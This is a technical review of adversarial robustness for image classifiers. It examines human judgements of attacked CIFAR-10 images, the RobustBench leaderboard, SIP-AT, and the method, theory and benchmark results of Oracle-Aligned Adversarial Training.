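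The best training target for a deceptive image would be the new class. An ambiguous image is closer to Tramèr and colleagues' garbage label, but an ordinary classifier cannot output that label, so the nearest available target is a soft label. A one-hot target on the original class is wrong for both kinds of image. Two years before this study, Addepalli and colleagues built a training method on the distinction between perturbed images that keep their human label (Oracle-Invariant) and those that don't (Oracle-Sensitive).

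Invalid images account for just over a quarter of the network's failures. At least some of the labellers could still see the right object in the other 1,902 images that fooled it. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test set, robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study also doesn't count invariance-based examples, in which an attack changes what people see but not the network's answer. It covers only images the network got wrong, so any such examples would be among the 7,371 images that nobody relabelled. Tramèr and colleagues collected this kind of image on MNIST, so the two studies measure opposite errors and their percentages are not comparable.

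### The 90% ceiling

From the same answers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. The three people were right on about 1,675 of the 2,629 images on average, or 64%. The estimate then assumes that they would have labelled all of the other 7,371 images correctly:

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%$$

The same calculation for GPT-4, which got 1,160 images right, gives 85.31%.

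The assumption makes 90.46% an upper bound for these three people on these images, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. If they had misread 3% of the 7,371, the figure would drop to about 88%. But the attack didn't cause all of their mistakes. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also misread between 11% and 15% of the clean ones. The network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 before any attack, so the photographs were probably difficult. The claim that a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label is therefore somewhat too strong. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, and a few may have been unreadable before the attack.

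Three labellers are a very small sample, and all belonged to the research group and knew CIFAR-10 well. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images into a public quiz so that others could add to the estimate. Even with more labellers, the study would not measure how people would cope with perturbations designed to fool people, because AutoAttack searched for images that fool one particular network.

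What makes the 90% figure interesting is that a quite different calculation arrives at nearly the same number. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic image sets of various sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For synthetic images of ideal quality, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of weights in the network, D the number of training images and L the TRADES loss. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero, but the loss never falls below 0.48. A straight line fitted to the training runs converts loss into robust accuracy:

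$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times L$$

For L = 0.48 this gives 0.898, or about 90%. Reaching this level would be infeasible in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which would take 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024 roughly 3,000 years.

The agreement between the two numbers is suggestive, but both are uncertain. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same kind of data has a minimum loss of 0.52, which the line converts to about 87%. The line must bend somewhere, because it predicts 126% accuracy at zero loss, and the plateau is about sixteen points above the highest accuracy the researchers had measured. The human figure may also change. Earlier work cited in the paper found that adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust, so attacks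 on a future network with 85% robust accuracy might produce images that people find harder than the ones in this study.

### The record in 2026

The network from this study still held first place for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench in April 2026, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The next entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack that replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy, so MeanSparse is second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figures instead and names MeanSparse as the most robust model.

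Progress on the leaderboard has stalled, though it may have continued elsewhere. Bunzel counted 98 robust networks in this category, none published after 2024. RobustBench shows only the networks in its collection, so it would miss a better result that nobody had added.

Bunzel is mainly interested in how much clean accuracy networks lose in exchange for robustness. The 98 networks average 87.5% on unperturbed images, 12 points below the 99.5% of the best standard-trained network. Part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures. Compared with standard-trained networks of the same or a closely related design, they lose 7.6 points on average.

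### Noticing a perturbation and seeing another object

Another observation at 8/255 came out of a dispute over a defence that combines predictions made at several image resolutions and from several layers of a network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) responded to a paper that claimed to have broken this defence, which Fort had co-designed. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 bound from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the error.

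Fort then ran attacks that stayed within 8/255 and reported that the successful ones often affected human perception too. One attack changed the network's prediction from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". Fort showed both images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes to choose from, and most people chose the network's new prediction. This fits the deceptive images in the CIFAR-10 study, but the evidence is weak because there were only two images, the short list made the wrong class easier to pick, and Fort had an interest in the defence.

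*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which tested instead whether people could tell that a picture had been perturbed. Each of the 330 participants saw ten bird photographs in five versions, one clean and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They missed most of the smallest perturbations, but spotted a majority of those at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

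So perturbations at the usual bound can be visible, at least in photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and to people who know what to look for. But participants were not asked which bird they saw. Someone can notice an odd texture in a picture of a sparrow and still recognise the sparrow, so we can't use these detection rates to estimate how often the right label changes.

### Keeping the picture the same

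Invalid images matter for training as well as testing, because a network trained on them learns wrong answers. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in training can produce invalid images, even though these attacks are weaker than AutoAttack. In the one case they show, a horse looks like either a dog or a horse after ten steps of PGD, but the training label is still "horse". They did not measure how often this happens, and they suggested removing such images from training.

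The defences in the rest of this literature respond by changing the target. Redgrave and Czajka keep the original label and restrict the attack, so that the object in the picture stays intact. Their method, SIP-AT, needs a map M for every training image, with the value 1 for each pixel that matters to the classification and 0 for the rest. After PGD has computed a perturbation δ, the trainer replaces it with

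$$\delta' = \delta \cdot (1 - M)$$

which sets the change to zero wherever M is 1. For the bird photographs, M can be an outline of the bird that a person has drawn. This brings human judgement into training at a manageable cost, because each photograph needs only one outline. Without human outlines, an adversarially trained network can supply the map. Redgrave and Czajka take its gradient with respect to the image and mark the smallest set of pixels that accounts for half of the gradient's total magnitude.

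At test time the attacker may change any pixel. The results under AutoAttack were mixed:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Clean accuracy, SIP-AT | Robust accuracy at 8/255, PGD training | Robust accuracy at 8/255, SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, computed maps | 74.4% | 82.3% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34, computed maps | 83.9% | 86.1% | 45.5% | 36.5% |
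| Birds, ResNet-50, human outlines | 34.6% | 52.3% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, computed maps | 34.6% | 57.2% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

Clean accuracy improved in every case. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and fell by nine points on the larger one. On the bird images, human outlines gave lower clean accuracy than computed maps but greater robustness to attack. The computed maps sometimes included objects beside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder, which help identify the species in the dataset but don't show what the bird looks like.

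The baselines in this comparison are weak. Redgrave and Czajka's WideResNet trained with TRADES reached only 26.7% at 8/255, whereas the original TRADES network, also a WideResNet-34, has 53.08% on RobustBench. Some of SIP-AT's advantage may therefore disappear with better-tuned training. Protecting the object also may not be enough to preserve the label, because an attack that can't change a horse can still draw something that looks like a dog next to it. Redgrave and Czajka did not test this, as they did not ask people to label the masked training images.

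## How Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training works

Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) lets the attack change any pixel and softens the target when the attack may have changed what the image shows. Addepalli and colleagues designed it for a perturbation bound of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some attacked images still look like the original and others start to look like something else. OA-AT is a variant of TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). For the first three quarters of training, the target is the network's prediction on the clean image, as in TRADES. In the last quarter, OA-AT alternates between two losses, one for images whose class may have changed and one for images whose class should have stayed the same.

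### Two sets of images and three goals

Let O(x) be the label that a person would probably give to image x, and S(x) the box of images within the bound around x. Addepalli and colleagues divide the box into an Oracle-Invariant set and an Oracle-Sensitive set:

$$OI(x)=\{\hat{x}\in S(x): O(\hat{x})=O(x)\},\qquad OS(x)=\{\hat{x}\in S(x): O(\hat{x})\neq O(x)\}$$

A frog on a slightly grainier background belongs to OI(x), and a frog that the attack has turned into a deer belongs to OS(x). Membership in either set depends only on the image and the bound, so an image stays in the same set while the network's weights change during training. Whether an image is an invariance-based adversarial example, by contrast, depends on a particular network's predictions.

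An ideal defence at 16/255 would meet three goals:

1. On Oracle-Invariant images, the network keeps its original answer.
2. On Oracle-Sensitive images, it changes its answer to the new human label.
3. On images that people can't classify, any answer is acceptable.

Checking the second goal would require human labels for perturbed images, so Addepalli and colleagues settled for goals they could measure: a good balance between clean and robust accuracy, robustness to every attack within 8/255, and robustness at 16/255 to attacks they expected to leave the class unchanged. These goals don't test whether the network predicts the correct new class when an attack does change the class.

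### The network as its own oracle

Human labels are even less practical during training. The CIFAR-10 training set has 49,000 images after 1,000 are set aside for validation, and the attack makes a new perturbed version of each one in every epoch (one pass through the training set). In the last quarter of a 110-epoch run, people would have to label about 1.4 million images. OA-AT avoids this by using two attacks, one expected to produce mostly Oracle-Sensitive images and the other mostly Oracle-Invariant ones.

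The first attack relies on the known tendency of an adversarially trained network's gradients to follow the shapes of objects. A large perturbation that follows these gradients often adds features of another class to the image, whereas one that follows a standard-trained network's gradients looks like noise. If the network's prediction changes from "frog" to "deer" at a large perturbation bound, a person may well see a deer too. OA-AT therefore uses the network's own prediction at a large bound in place of the oracle's.

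Addepalli and colleagues support this with example images but did not measure how often people agree with the network. A later study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough idea of agreement at a much smaller bound, 8/255, where people and the network chose the same wrong class for about 11% of the attacked images that fooled the network. Agreement should be higher at 24/255, the bound OA-AT uses for this purpose, because perturbations of about that size reliably misled people in earlier work. But a misled person doesn't necessarily choose the same class as the network.

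The substitute is also less reliable for some images than for others. Addepalli and colleagues noticed that low-contrast images often change class at 16/255, whereas high-contrast images still show the original object at 24/255. An attack at 24/255 can fool the network on both kinds, so the network may classify a high-contrast frog as a deer while a person still sees a frog. OA-AT cannot detect this mistake and applies the same loss to every image in a batch, whatever the image shows after the attack.

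### The schedule

The bound grows during training. At epoch t of T it is

$$\varepsilon_t=\max\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{4},\;\varepsilon_{\max}\cdot\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

When the maximum is 16/255 and training lasts 110 epochs, the bound stays at 4/255 for the first 27 epochs and then rises by about 0.15/255 per epoch. It passes 12/255, three quarters of the maximum, at epoch 83.

| Epochs | Bound | Attack steps | Attack maximises | Target |
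|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–27 | 4/255 | 5 | cross-entropy | prediction on the clean image |
| 28–82 | 4.1/255 to 11.9/255 | 10 | cross-entropy | prediction on the clean image |
| 83–110, even-numbered batches | 12.1/255 to 16/255 | 10 | cross-entropy, within 24/255 | mixture of the predictions on the clean image and on the image perturbed at 24/255 |
| 83–110, odd-numbered batches | 12.1/255 to 16/255 | 10 | cross-entropy minus λ·LPIPS | prediction on the clean image |

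LPIPS is a measure of how different two images look. In all four rows, the training loss has the form

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,t\big)$$

where t is now the target from the last column.

*Supplementary Material*, the appendix to the 2022 paper by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, gives the settings for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The weight β is 1.5 until the bound reaches 12/255 and then rises steadily to 3. As β rises, the weight λ of the LPIPS term rises from 0 to 1, and α, the share of the clean prediction in the mixed target, falls from 1 to 0.8.

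At epoch 88, for example, the bound is 16 × 88/110 = 12.8, on a scale of 0 to 255. That is one fifth of the way from 12 to 16, so α has fallen by one fifth of 0.2, to 0.96. λ is 0.2, and β is 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. The two new losses start out almost identical to the old one and gradually diverge from it.

Most of an OA-AT network's training is ordinary adversarial training with a growing bound. The mixed target appears in only about one eighth of all batches, late in training, when the learning rate is low. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, follows a cosine schedule. If it follows the usual curve from 0.2 down to zero, it is about 0.019 at epoch 88 and 0.005 at epoch 99. The last quarter of the run then accounts for only 2.5% of the learning rate summed over all epochs, and α and λ reach their final values when the rate is close to zero. These small updates can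 still matter, since networks often improve noticeably when the learning rate drops.

Addepalli and colleagues justify the ordinary phase by calling perturbations up to 12/255 imperceptible, but elsewhere in the paper they set the limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The bound passes 8/255 at epoch 56, so the network trains on larger perturbations for 27 epochs without allowing for visible changes to the image. The mismatch is greater on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They set the limit there at 4/255 and the maximum bound at 12/255, so ordinary training continues up to 9/255.

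### Differences from TRADES and AWP

The OA-AT attack maximises the cross-entropy with the label, whereas the TRADES attack maximises the KL divergence from the clean prediction. Addepalli and colleagues chose cross-entropy because they consider KL-based attacks weaker. They cite one of their own training runs as evidence, but in their results table they describe that run as a change to the weight-perturbation step, so it may not test the attack. On SVHN they kept the KL attack, which gave higher clean accuracy there.

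OA-AT also changes the AWP step. Ordinary AWP computes its displacement of the weights on the attacked image x + δ, whereas OA-AT computes it on x + 2δ, using the classification loss. With the perturbation doubled, a pixel can differ from the original by up to 25.6 at epoch 88 and 32 at the last epoch. Addepalli and colleagues made this change to get a smoother loss surface, where the loss changes less when the weights shift.

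The paper also says that perturbations of 32/255 often change the human label, so the original label will be wrong for many of the doubled images. These wrong labels do less harm than they would in the training loss, because AWP uses the doubled images only to choose the direction in which it displaces the weights, and the network is never trained to predict the original labels for them.

The published pseudocode leaves out the AWP step and the weights β and λ, so implementing it as printed gives a different method.

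### The mixed target

On even-numbered batches in the last quarter, the trainer builds the target in four steps:

1. Starting from a random point within 4/255 of the clean image, run PGD within the larger reference bound ε_ref = 24/255. Call the result δ̂.
2. Record the network's predictions on the clean image x and on x + δ̂.
3. Cut δ̂ back to the current bound, which gives the training perturbation δ.
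4. Mix the two predictions and train the prediction on x + δ towards the mixture:

$$t=\alpha\,f_\theta(x)+(1-\alpha)\,f_\theta(x+\hat{\delta})$$

Suppose that at epoch 88 the attack has raised one pixel value by 21 and another by 9. Step 3 reduces the first change to 12.8 and leaves the second unchanged. The training image is therefore a less strongly perturbed version of the image used for the reference prediction, and both contain traces of the same deer.

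The following predictions are invented for illustration. On the clean image the network predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for frog, deer and all other classes together, and at 24/255 it predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). With α at its final value of 0.8, the target is

$$0.8\times(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1)+0.2\times(0.1,\,0.8,\,0.1)=(0.66,\,0.24,\,0.10)$$

At epoch 88, with α = 0.96, the same predictions give (0.772, 0.128, 0.1), which barely differs from the clean prediction.

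To see how this changes training, write p for the student's prediction on the training image, q for the clean prediction and r for the prediction at 24/255. If the loss is KL(t‖p) and the target is held constant, the gradient with respect to the logits is

$$p-t=\alpha(p-q)+(1-\alpha)(p-r)$$

The mixed target therefore pulls the student strongly towards the clean prediction and more weakly towards the large-bound prediction. Suppose the student predicts (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The gradient is (−0.4, 0.4, 0) with the clean prediction as the target and (−0.26, 0.26, 0) with the mixed target, so the mixed target still moves the student towards "frog", but about a third less strongly. If the student already predicts (0.75, 0.15, 0.1), the mixed target gives a gradient of (0.09, −0.09, 0), which makes the student less sure of "frog".

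The target still ranks "frog" first in both cases. With α = 0.8, even if the large-bound prediction gives another class a probability of 1, that class can overtake the clean prediction's top class in the target only if it trails by less than 0.25 on the clean image. Training on labeled clean images usually makes the gap larger. OA-AT therefore lowers the network's confidence on Oracle-Sensitive images but seldom trains it to predict the new label, which falls well short of the second ideal goal. Addepalli and colleagues describe the aim more modestly as partial sensitivity.

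A higher reference bound, ε_ref, lets the attack change the image more, so the model's prediction on the attacked image should better indicate what a person would see. But an attack designed for a large bound becomes much weaker when the trainer reduces it to fit a smaller one. Addepalli and colleagues found that raising ε_ref increased clean accuracy and eventually lowered robust accuracy, and they chose 24/255.

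### Which way α moves, and the order of the KL terms

The 2022 paper's main text says that α increases over training, but its supplement says that α falls from 1 to 0.8. A 2021 workshop version by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness Beyond Perceptual Limits*, also says that α increases.

The supplement is almost certainly right. In the printed formula, α multiplies the clean prediction, so α = 1 gives ordinary training and is a natural starting point. Lowering α gives the large-bound prediction more influence as the bound grows and more pictures change class. If α rose to 1 instead, the allowance for changed pictures would disappear when the perturbations were largest. Addepalli and colleagues also report that a higher α lowers clean accuracy because the network must fit Oracle-Sensitive images, which makes sense only if α is the clean prediction's share.

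The printed order of the KL terms, KL(p‖t), is the reverse of the one in TRADES and may not match what the code computes. OA-AT uses PyTorch, whose KL function takes the prediction p as its first argument but calculates KL(t‖p), so the printed formula could be copying the order of the arguments.

In the frog example, the order hardly matters. For a student prediction of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and the mixed target, the loss is 0.167 with the prediction first and 0.154 with the target first. It makes a large difference when the network is very confident on the clean image. Take a clean prediction of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), a student prediction of (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) and the same large-bound prediction as before:

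| Target | KL(p‖t), prediction first | KL(t‖p), target first |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction only | 2.75 | 0.68 |
| Mixed target, α = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

When the prediction comes first, the loss heavily penalises any class to which the student assigns a high probability and the target assigns almost none. Mixing in a little of the large-bound prediction removes most of that penalty and lowers the loss by almost 90%, compared with less than 60% when the target comes first. The mixed target could therefore have a considerably stronger effect under the printed formula than under the usual TRADES order.

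The settings also vary with the network. Addepalli and colleagues' sample training command for a WideResNet-34, published with their code, sets the mixing coefficient to 0.45 and the reference bound to 16/255. If 0.45 is the final value of α, the target in the frog example would be (0.415, 0.485, 0.10), and "deer" would now have the highest probability.

But the lower reference bound changes the effect of the mixture. At the last epoch the current bound is also 16/255, so step 3 cuts nothing back, and the student trains on the same image that supplied the reference prediction. In the gradient above, r then equals p, and only α(p − q) remains. With the target first and held constant, the mixture has the same effect as giving the ordinary loss a smaller weight on that batch, and it no longer pulls the student towards a new class.

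### The LPIPS attack

Odd-numbered batches in the last quarter train the network to resist perturbations that leave the class alone. Query attacks such as Square seem to produce suitable images, but they need thousands of queries per image, compared with ten gradient steps for PGD. PGD is fast enough, but on a robust network it tends to change the picture. OA-AT therefore adds a penalty for visible change and looks for the perturbation that maximises

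$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)$$

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, although a higher value means the images are less similar. To compute it, the trainer runs both images through a neural network, compares the activations in its intermediate layers, and adds up the distances. Two images can differ in thousands of pixels and still have a small LPIPS distance if the network represents them nearly the same way.

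Earlier studies with human participants found that LPIPS matches people's judgements of similarity well. LPIPS usually uses a standard-trained AlexNet, but this network was unsuitable for OA-AT. Addepalli and colleagues computed LPIPS distances for two groups of perturbed images at bounds from 4/255 to 32/255. They treated images made by attacking a PGD-trained network as Oracle-Sensitive and images made by attacking a standard-trained network as Oracle-Invariant. The distances computed with AlexNet did not distinguish the two groups, whereas those computed with a PGD-trained ResNet-18 separated them clearly.

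This is probably because a standard-trained network's activations also react strongly to noise that people barely notice. A robust network has learned to ignore such noise, so its activations should change mainly when the object changes. The test doesn't prove this, because Addepalli and colleagues grouped the images by which network they had attacked and didn't ask people what the images showed. A robust network might also react more strongly to the first group because the attack had targeted a network of its own kind. The earlier human studies can't supply the missing human judgments, because OA-AT replaces the network they examined.

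OA-AT does not train a separate robust network for LPIPS. It keeps a running average of the weights of the network in training:

$$\bar{\theta}\leftarrow 0.995\,\bar{\theta}+0.005\,\theta$$

If the trainer updates the average after every training step, the influence of any one set of weights halves after about 138 steps. Without the averaging, each step would change the LPIPS distances as well as the classifier under attack. The average changes more slowly than the classifier, and Addepalli and colleagues found that using it made results vary less between training runs. The network has had 82 epochs of adversarial training by the time the LPIPS penalty starts, so its average is already fairly robust.

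The penalty adds little to the total training time. On one V100 GPU, Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs in 7 hours and 16 minutes with OA-AT, compared with 7 hours and 27 minutes with AWP. OA-AT probably offsets the extra computation late in training by using five attack steps instead of ten for the first 27 epochs.

The target on these batches is the prediction on the clean image alone. That is correct if the penalty really keeps the class unchanged.

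Addepalli and colleagues tried a second penalty, based on a network trained to distinguish the two kinds of perturbation. For Oracle-Sensitive examples, they paired images with their own perturbations. For Oracle-Invariant examples, they shuffled the perturbations, so an image of a frog might be paired with the perturbation for a truck. Both groups contained the same perturbations, so the network could distinguish them only by whether a perturbation matched the shapes in its image. The attack then favoured perturbations that didn't match the image. OA-AT uses LPIPS instead because it gave better results in training.

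### The two-feature model

Addepalli and colleagues offer a small mathematical model to explain why attacks on robust networks change the picture. They took it from an earlier paper by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, for example 0.9, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} are d noisy features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation 1, where μ is small.

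The first feature represents what a person sees, so changing it changes the oracle's label. Each of the others contains a faint trace of the label that a person would not notice.

A standard-trained classifier can do very well by averaging the faint features. With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, the average multiplied by y has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 2μ, or 0.06, can move every mean from μy to −μy, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The attack leaves x₁ unchanged, so a person would see no difference. This is Observation 1, that attacks on a standard-trained classifier produce Oracle-Invariant images.

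Tsipras and colleagues proved a more general limit. Under the same attack, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − γ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma$$

For p = 0.9 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 9 × 0.01 = 9%. A classifier can exceed 90% accuracy in this model only by relying on the faint features, which an attacker can reverse.

A robust classifier uses only the sign of x₁ and is right 90% of the time. An attacker can change its prediction only by changing x₁, the feature that people see. From this, Addepalli and colleagues conclude that attacks on a robust classifier produce Oracle-Sensitive images (Observation 2).

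That conclusion doesn't follow at the bound they use. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.06 can move x₁ only from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign and the human label unchanged. The attacker would need a bound above 1 to change the sign. In the model, an attack on a robust classifier does push against the feature that people use, but the label changes only when the bound is large enough. OA-AT needs only this weaker conclusion, since it takes its substitute answer from a large bound.

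The model also assumes the most important point, that a single feature matters to both people and the robust classifier and all the others are invisible. A real robust network can rely on features that people ignore, such as the brightness counts that survived adversarial training on MNIST. An attack could change such a network's prediction without changing what a person sees.

### Theorem 1 and the weight of the penalty

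Theorem 1 in the supplement states that, for some positive λ, the LPIPS attack gives an Oracle-Invariant image when its perturbation δ* maximises the cross-entropy minus λ·LPIPS. The proof is by contradiction. If the image were Oracle-Sensitive, the robust network's activations would differ clearly from those for the clean image, and the LPIPS distance would be well above zero. As λ grows, the penalty would push the objective towards minus infinity, so that image could not maximise it.

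The argument works because the attacker can always leave the image alone. With δ = 0 the LPIPS distance is zero, and the best perturbation must score at least as well. Therefore

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta^*)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta^*)-\mathrm{CE}(x)}{\lambda}$$

where CE(x) is short for the cross-entropy of the network's prediction on x with the label y. Suppose an attack can raise the cross-entropy from 0.2 to at most 3.2. The LPIPS distance is then at most 3 for λ = 1 and at most 0.03 for λ = 100. As λ increases, the best image becomes indistinguishable from the clean one to the network that computes LPIPS. An unperturbed image is certainly Oracle-Invariant, but it is useless for adversarial training. The theorem does not say that any λ gives an image that keeps its class and still fools the network.

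Suppose every Oracle-Sensitive image in the box has an LPIPS distance of at least m from the clean image, and the attack can raise the cross-entropy by at most R. The inequality then gives a useful guarantee: any λ above R/m produces an Oracle-Invariant result. For λ = 1, the final value in OA-AT, m would have to be greater than R, which is 3 in the example. Addepalli and colleagues give no estimate of m. Even with an estimate, the guarantee would cover only the exact maximum of the objective, which ten PGD steps only approximate.

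They chose λ by looking at images for the smallest value that turned attacks from Oracle-Sensitive to Oracle-Invariant, because a larger penalty weakens the attack more than necessary. With λ = 0, the perturbations were smooth, and at 24/255 and 32/255 they visibly altered the images. With λ = 1, the perturbations looked rougher, and the images stayed close to the originals.

Five sample images in the supplement by Addepalli and colleagues also show the drawback of a larger λ, which is a weaker attack. At 16/255, ordinary PGD changed the OA-AT network's prediction on four of the five images. The attack with λ = 1 changed it on three, and the attack with λ = 2 changed it on none.

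## What the tests of Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training show

Training at a large perturbation bound usually lowers clean accuracy a lot, and OA-AT avoids most of that loss. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Addepalli and colleagues, PGD training at 16/255 gave a ResNet-18 64.93% clean accuracy, about 16 points less than at 8/255, whereas OA-AT reached 80.24% at 16/255. OA-AT improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but the PGD network was still harder to fool at 16/255, the bound OA-AT was designed for.

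All four networks in this table were trained at 16/255. ExAT, an earlier method for large bounds, starts with a network trained at 8/255 and trains it for five more epochs at 16/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| AWP | 71.63% | 40.85% | 15.92% | 24.16% |
| ExAT with PGD | 72.04% | 49.24% | 23.01% | 30.21% |
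| OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

ExAT comes closest to OA-AT. The two are about equally robust at 16/255, but OA-AT's accuracy is eight points higher on clean inputs and two points higher at 8/255.

### The comparison with AWP

The main comparison is with AWP, which here means TRADES combined with adversarial weight perturbation. It was the best earlier defence on RobustBench that used no additional training images. Addepalli and colleagues trained it at 8/255. This did not put AWP at a disadvantage, because on the ResNet-18 it scored 19.66% under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 when trained at 8/255, and only 15.92% when trained at 16/255.

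On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, the largest network tested, OA-AT and AWP had almost the same clean accuracy, 85.32% and 85.36%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, OA-AT scored 58.04% and AWP scored 56.17%. The lead was larger at 16/255, where OA-AT classified 35.31% of images correctly under both the Square and RayS attacks, compared with 30.87% for AWP.

The results were similar for other networks and datasets. In this table, the smaller bound is 8/255 and the larger 16/255, except on SVHN, where they are 4/255 and 12/255. Each cell gives AWP's accuracy first and OA-AT's second.

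| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, smaller bound | Square and RayS, larger bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.47% / 80.24% | 49.87% / 50.88% | 27.20% / 29.56% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.88% / 61.70% | 25.52% / 26.77% | 11.85% / 13.87% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.73% / 65.73% | 29.59% / 30.35% | 14.96% / 17.15% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 91.91% / 94.61% | 75.72% / 77.96% | 35.49% / 39.24% |

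OA-AT's lead over AWP with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is too large to be explained by random variation between OA-AT runs. OA-AT led by 1.3 points under GAMA-PGD at 8/255, 3.1 under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 and 2.7 under Square at 16/255. Over three runs with different starting weights, the standard deviations of its accuracy on these tests were 0.12, 0.18 and 0.14 points, and that of its clean accuracy was 0.17. Addepalli and colleagues reported this spread only for OA-AT on ResNet-18, so it is less clear how much the other results would vary.

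Some of the OA-AT networks also used general training techniques. The WideResNet was trained with AutoAugment, which applies random combinations of changes to the training images, and with weight averaging. To see whether these techniques explained OA-AT's lead, Addepalli and colleagues tried them on AWP too. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment lowered the AWP WideResNet's accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 8/255 from 56.34% to 52.62%. Weight averaging alone raised the accuracy to 56.42%, about two points below OA-AT's 58.48%.

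AutoAugment made more difference on SVHN, where it raised AWP's accuracy under Square at 12/255 from 35.78% to 38.47% and cut OA-AT's lead from 3.8 points to 1.1. But it also lowered AWP's clean accuracy to 89.97%, nearly five points below OA-AT's, so OA-AT still had the better trade-off. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet, OA-AT's lead under AutoAttack is either 0.8 or 0.4 points, because the paper and its supplement give different figures for AWP (29.59% and 29.92%).

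OA-AT also did better than AWP against changes it had not trained on. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, OA-AT scored 64.08% under AutoAttack with a Euclidean bound of 0.5, compared with 60.68% for AWP. When the attacker could change only a few pixels, OA-AT scored 44.40% and AWP scored 39.09%. On common corruptions, such as blur and noise, the scores were 76.78% for OA-AT and 75.83% for AWP. The OA-AT network was trained with AutoAugment and this AWP network was not, so AutoAugment may account for part of the difference, especially on the corruptions.

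### What the oracle terms contribute

OA-AT changes several parts of AWP at once, and only two of the changes concern the oracle: the mixed target and the LPIPS penalty. An ablation, in which Addepalli and colleagues retrained the network with parts removed, gives an idea of what each contributes. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a final training bound of 16/255 in every row:

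| Version | Clean accuracy | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound, no oracle terms | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Growing bound, no oracle terms | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Growing bound, mixed target only | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
| Growing bound, LPIPS penalty only | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

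Most of the improvement comes from the growing bound. It adds 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and the two oracle terms together add another 3.1. At 8/255, the growing bound adds 2.9 points of robust accuracy and the oracle terms add 0.9.

At 16/255, the oracle terms lower robust accuracy by 2.2 points under GAMA-PGD and 0.9 points under Square. Without them, OA-AT is well ahead of AWP, with 24.93% against 19.66% under GAMA-PGD and 32.01% against 28.51% under Square. OA-AT's lead at this bound therefore comes from the rest of its training procedure. The oracle terms reduce that lead but raise clean accuracy.

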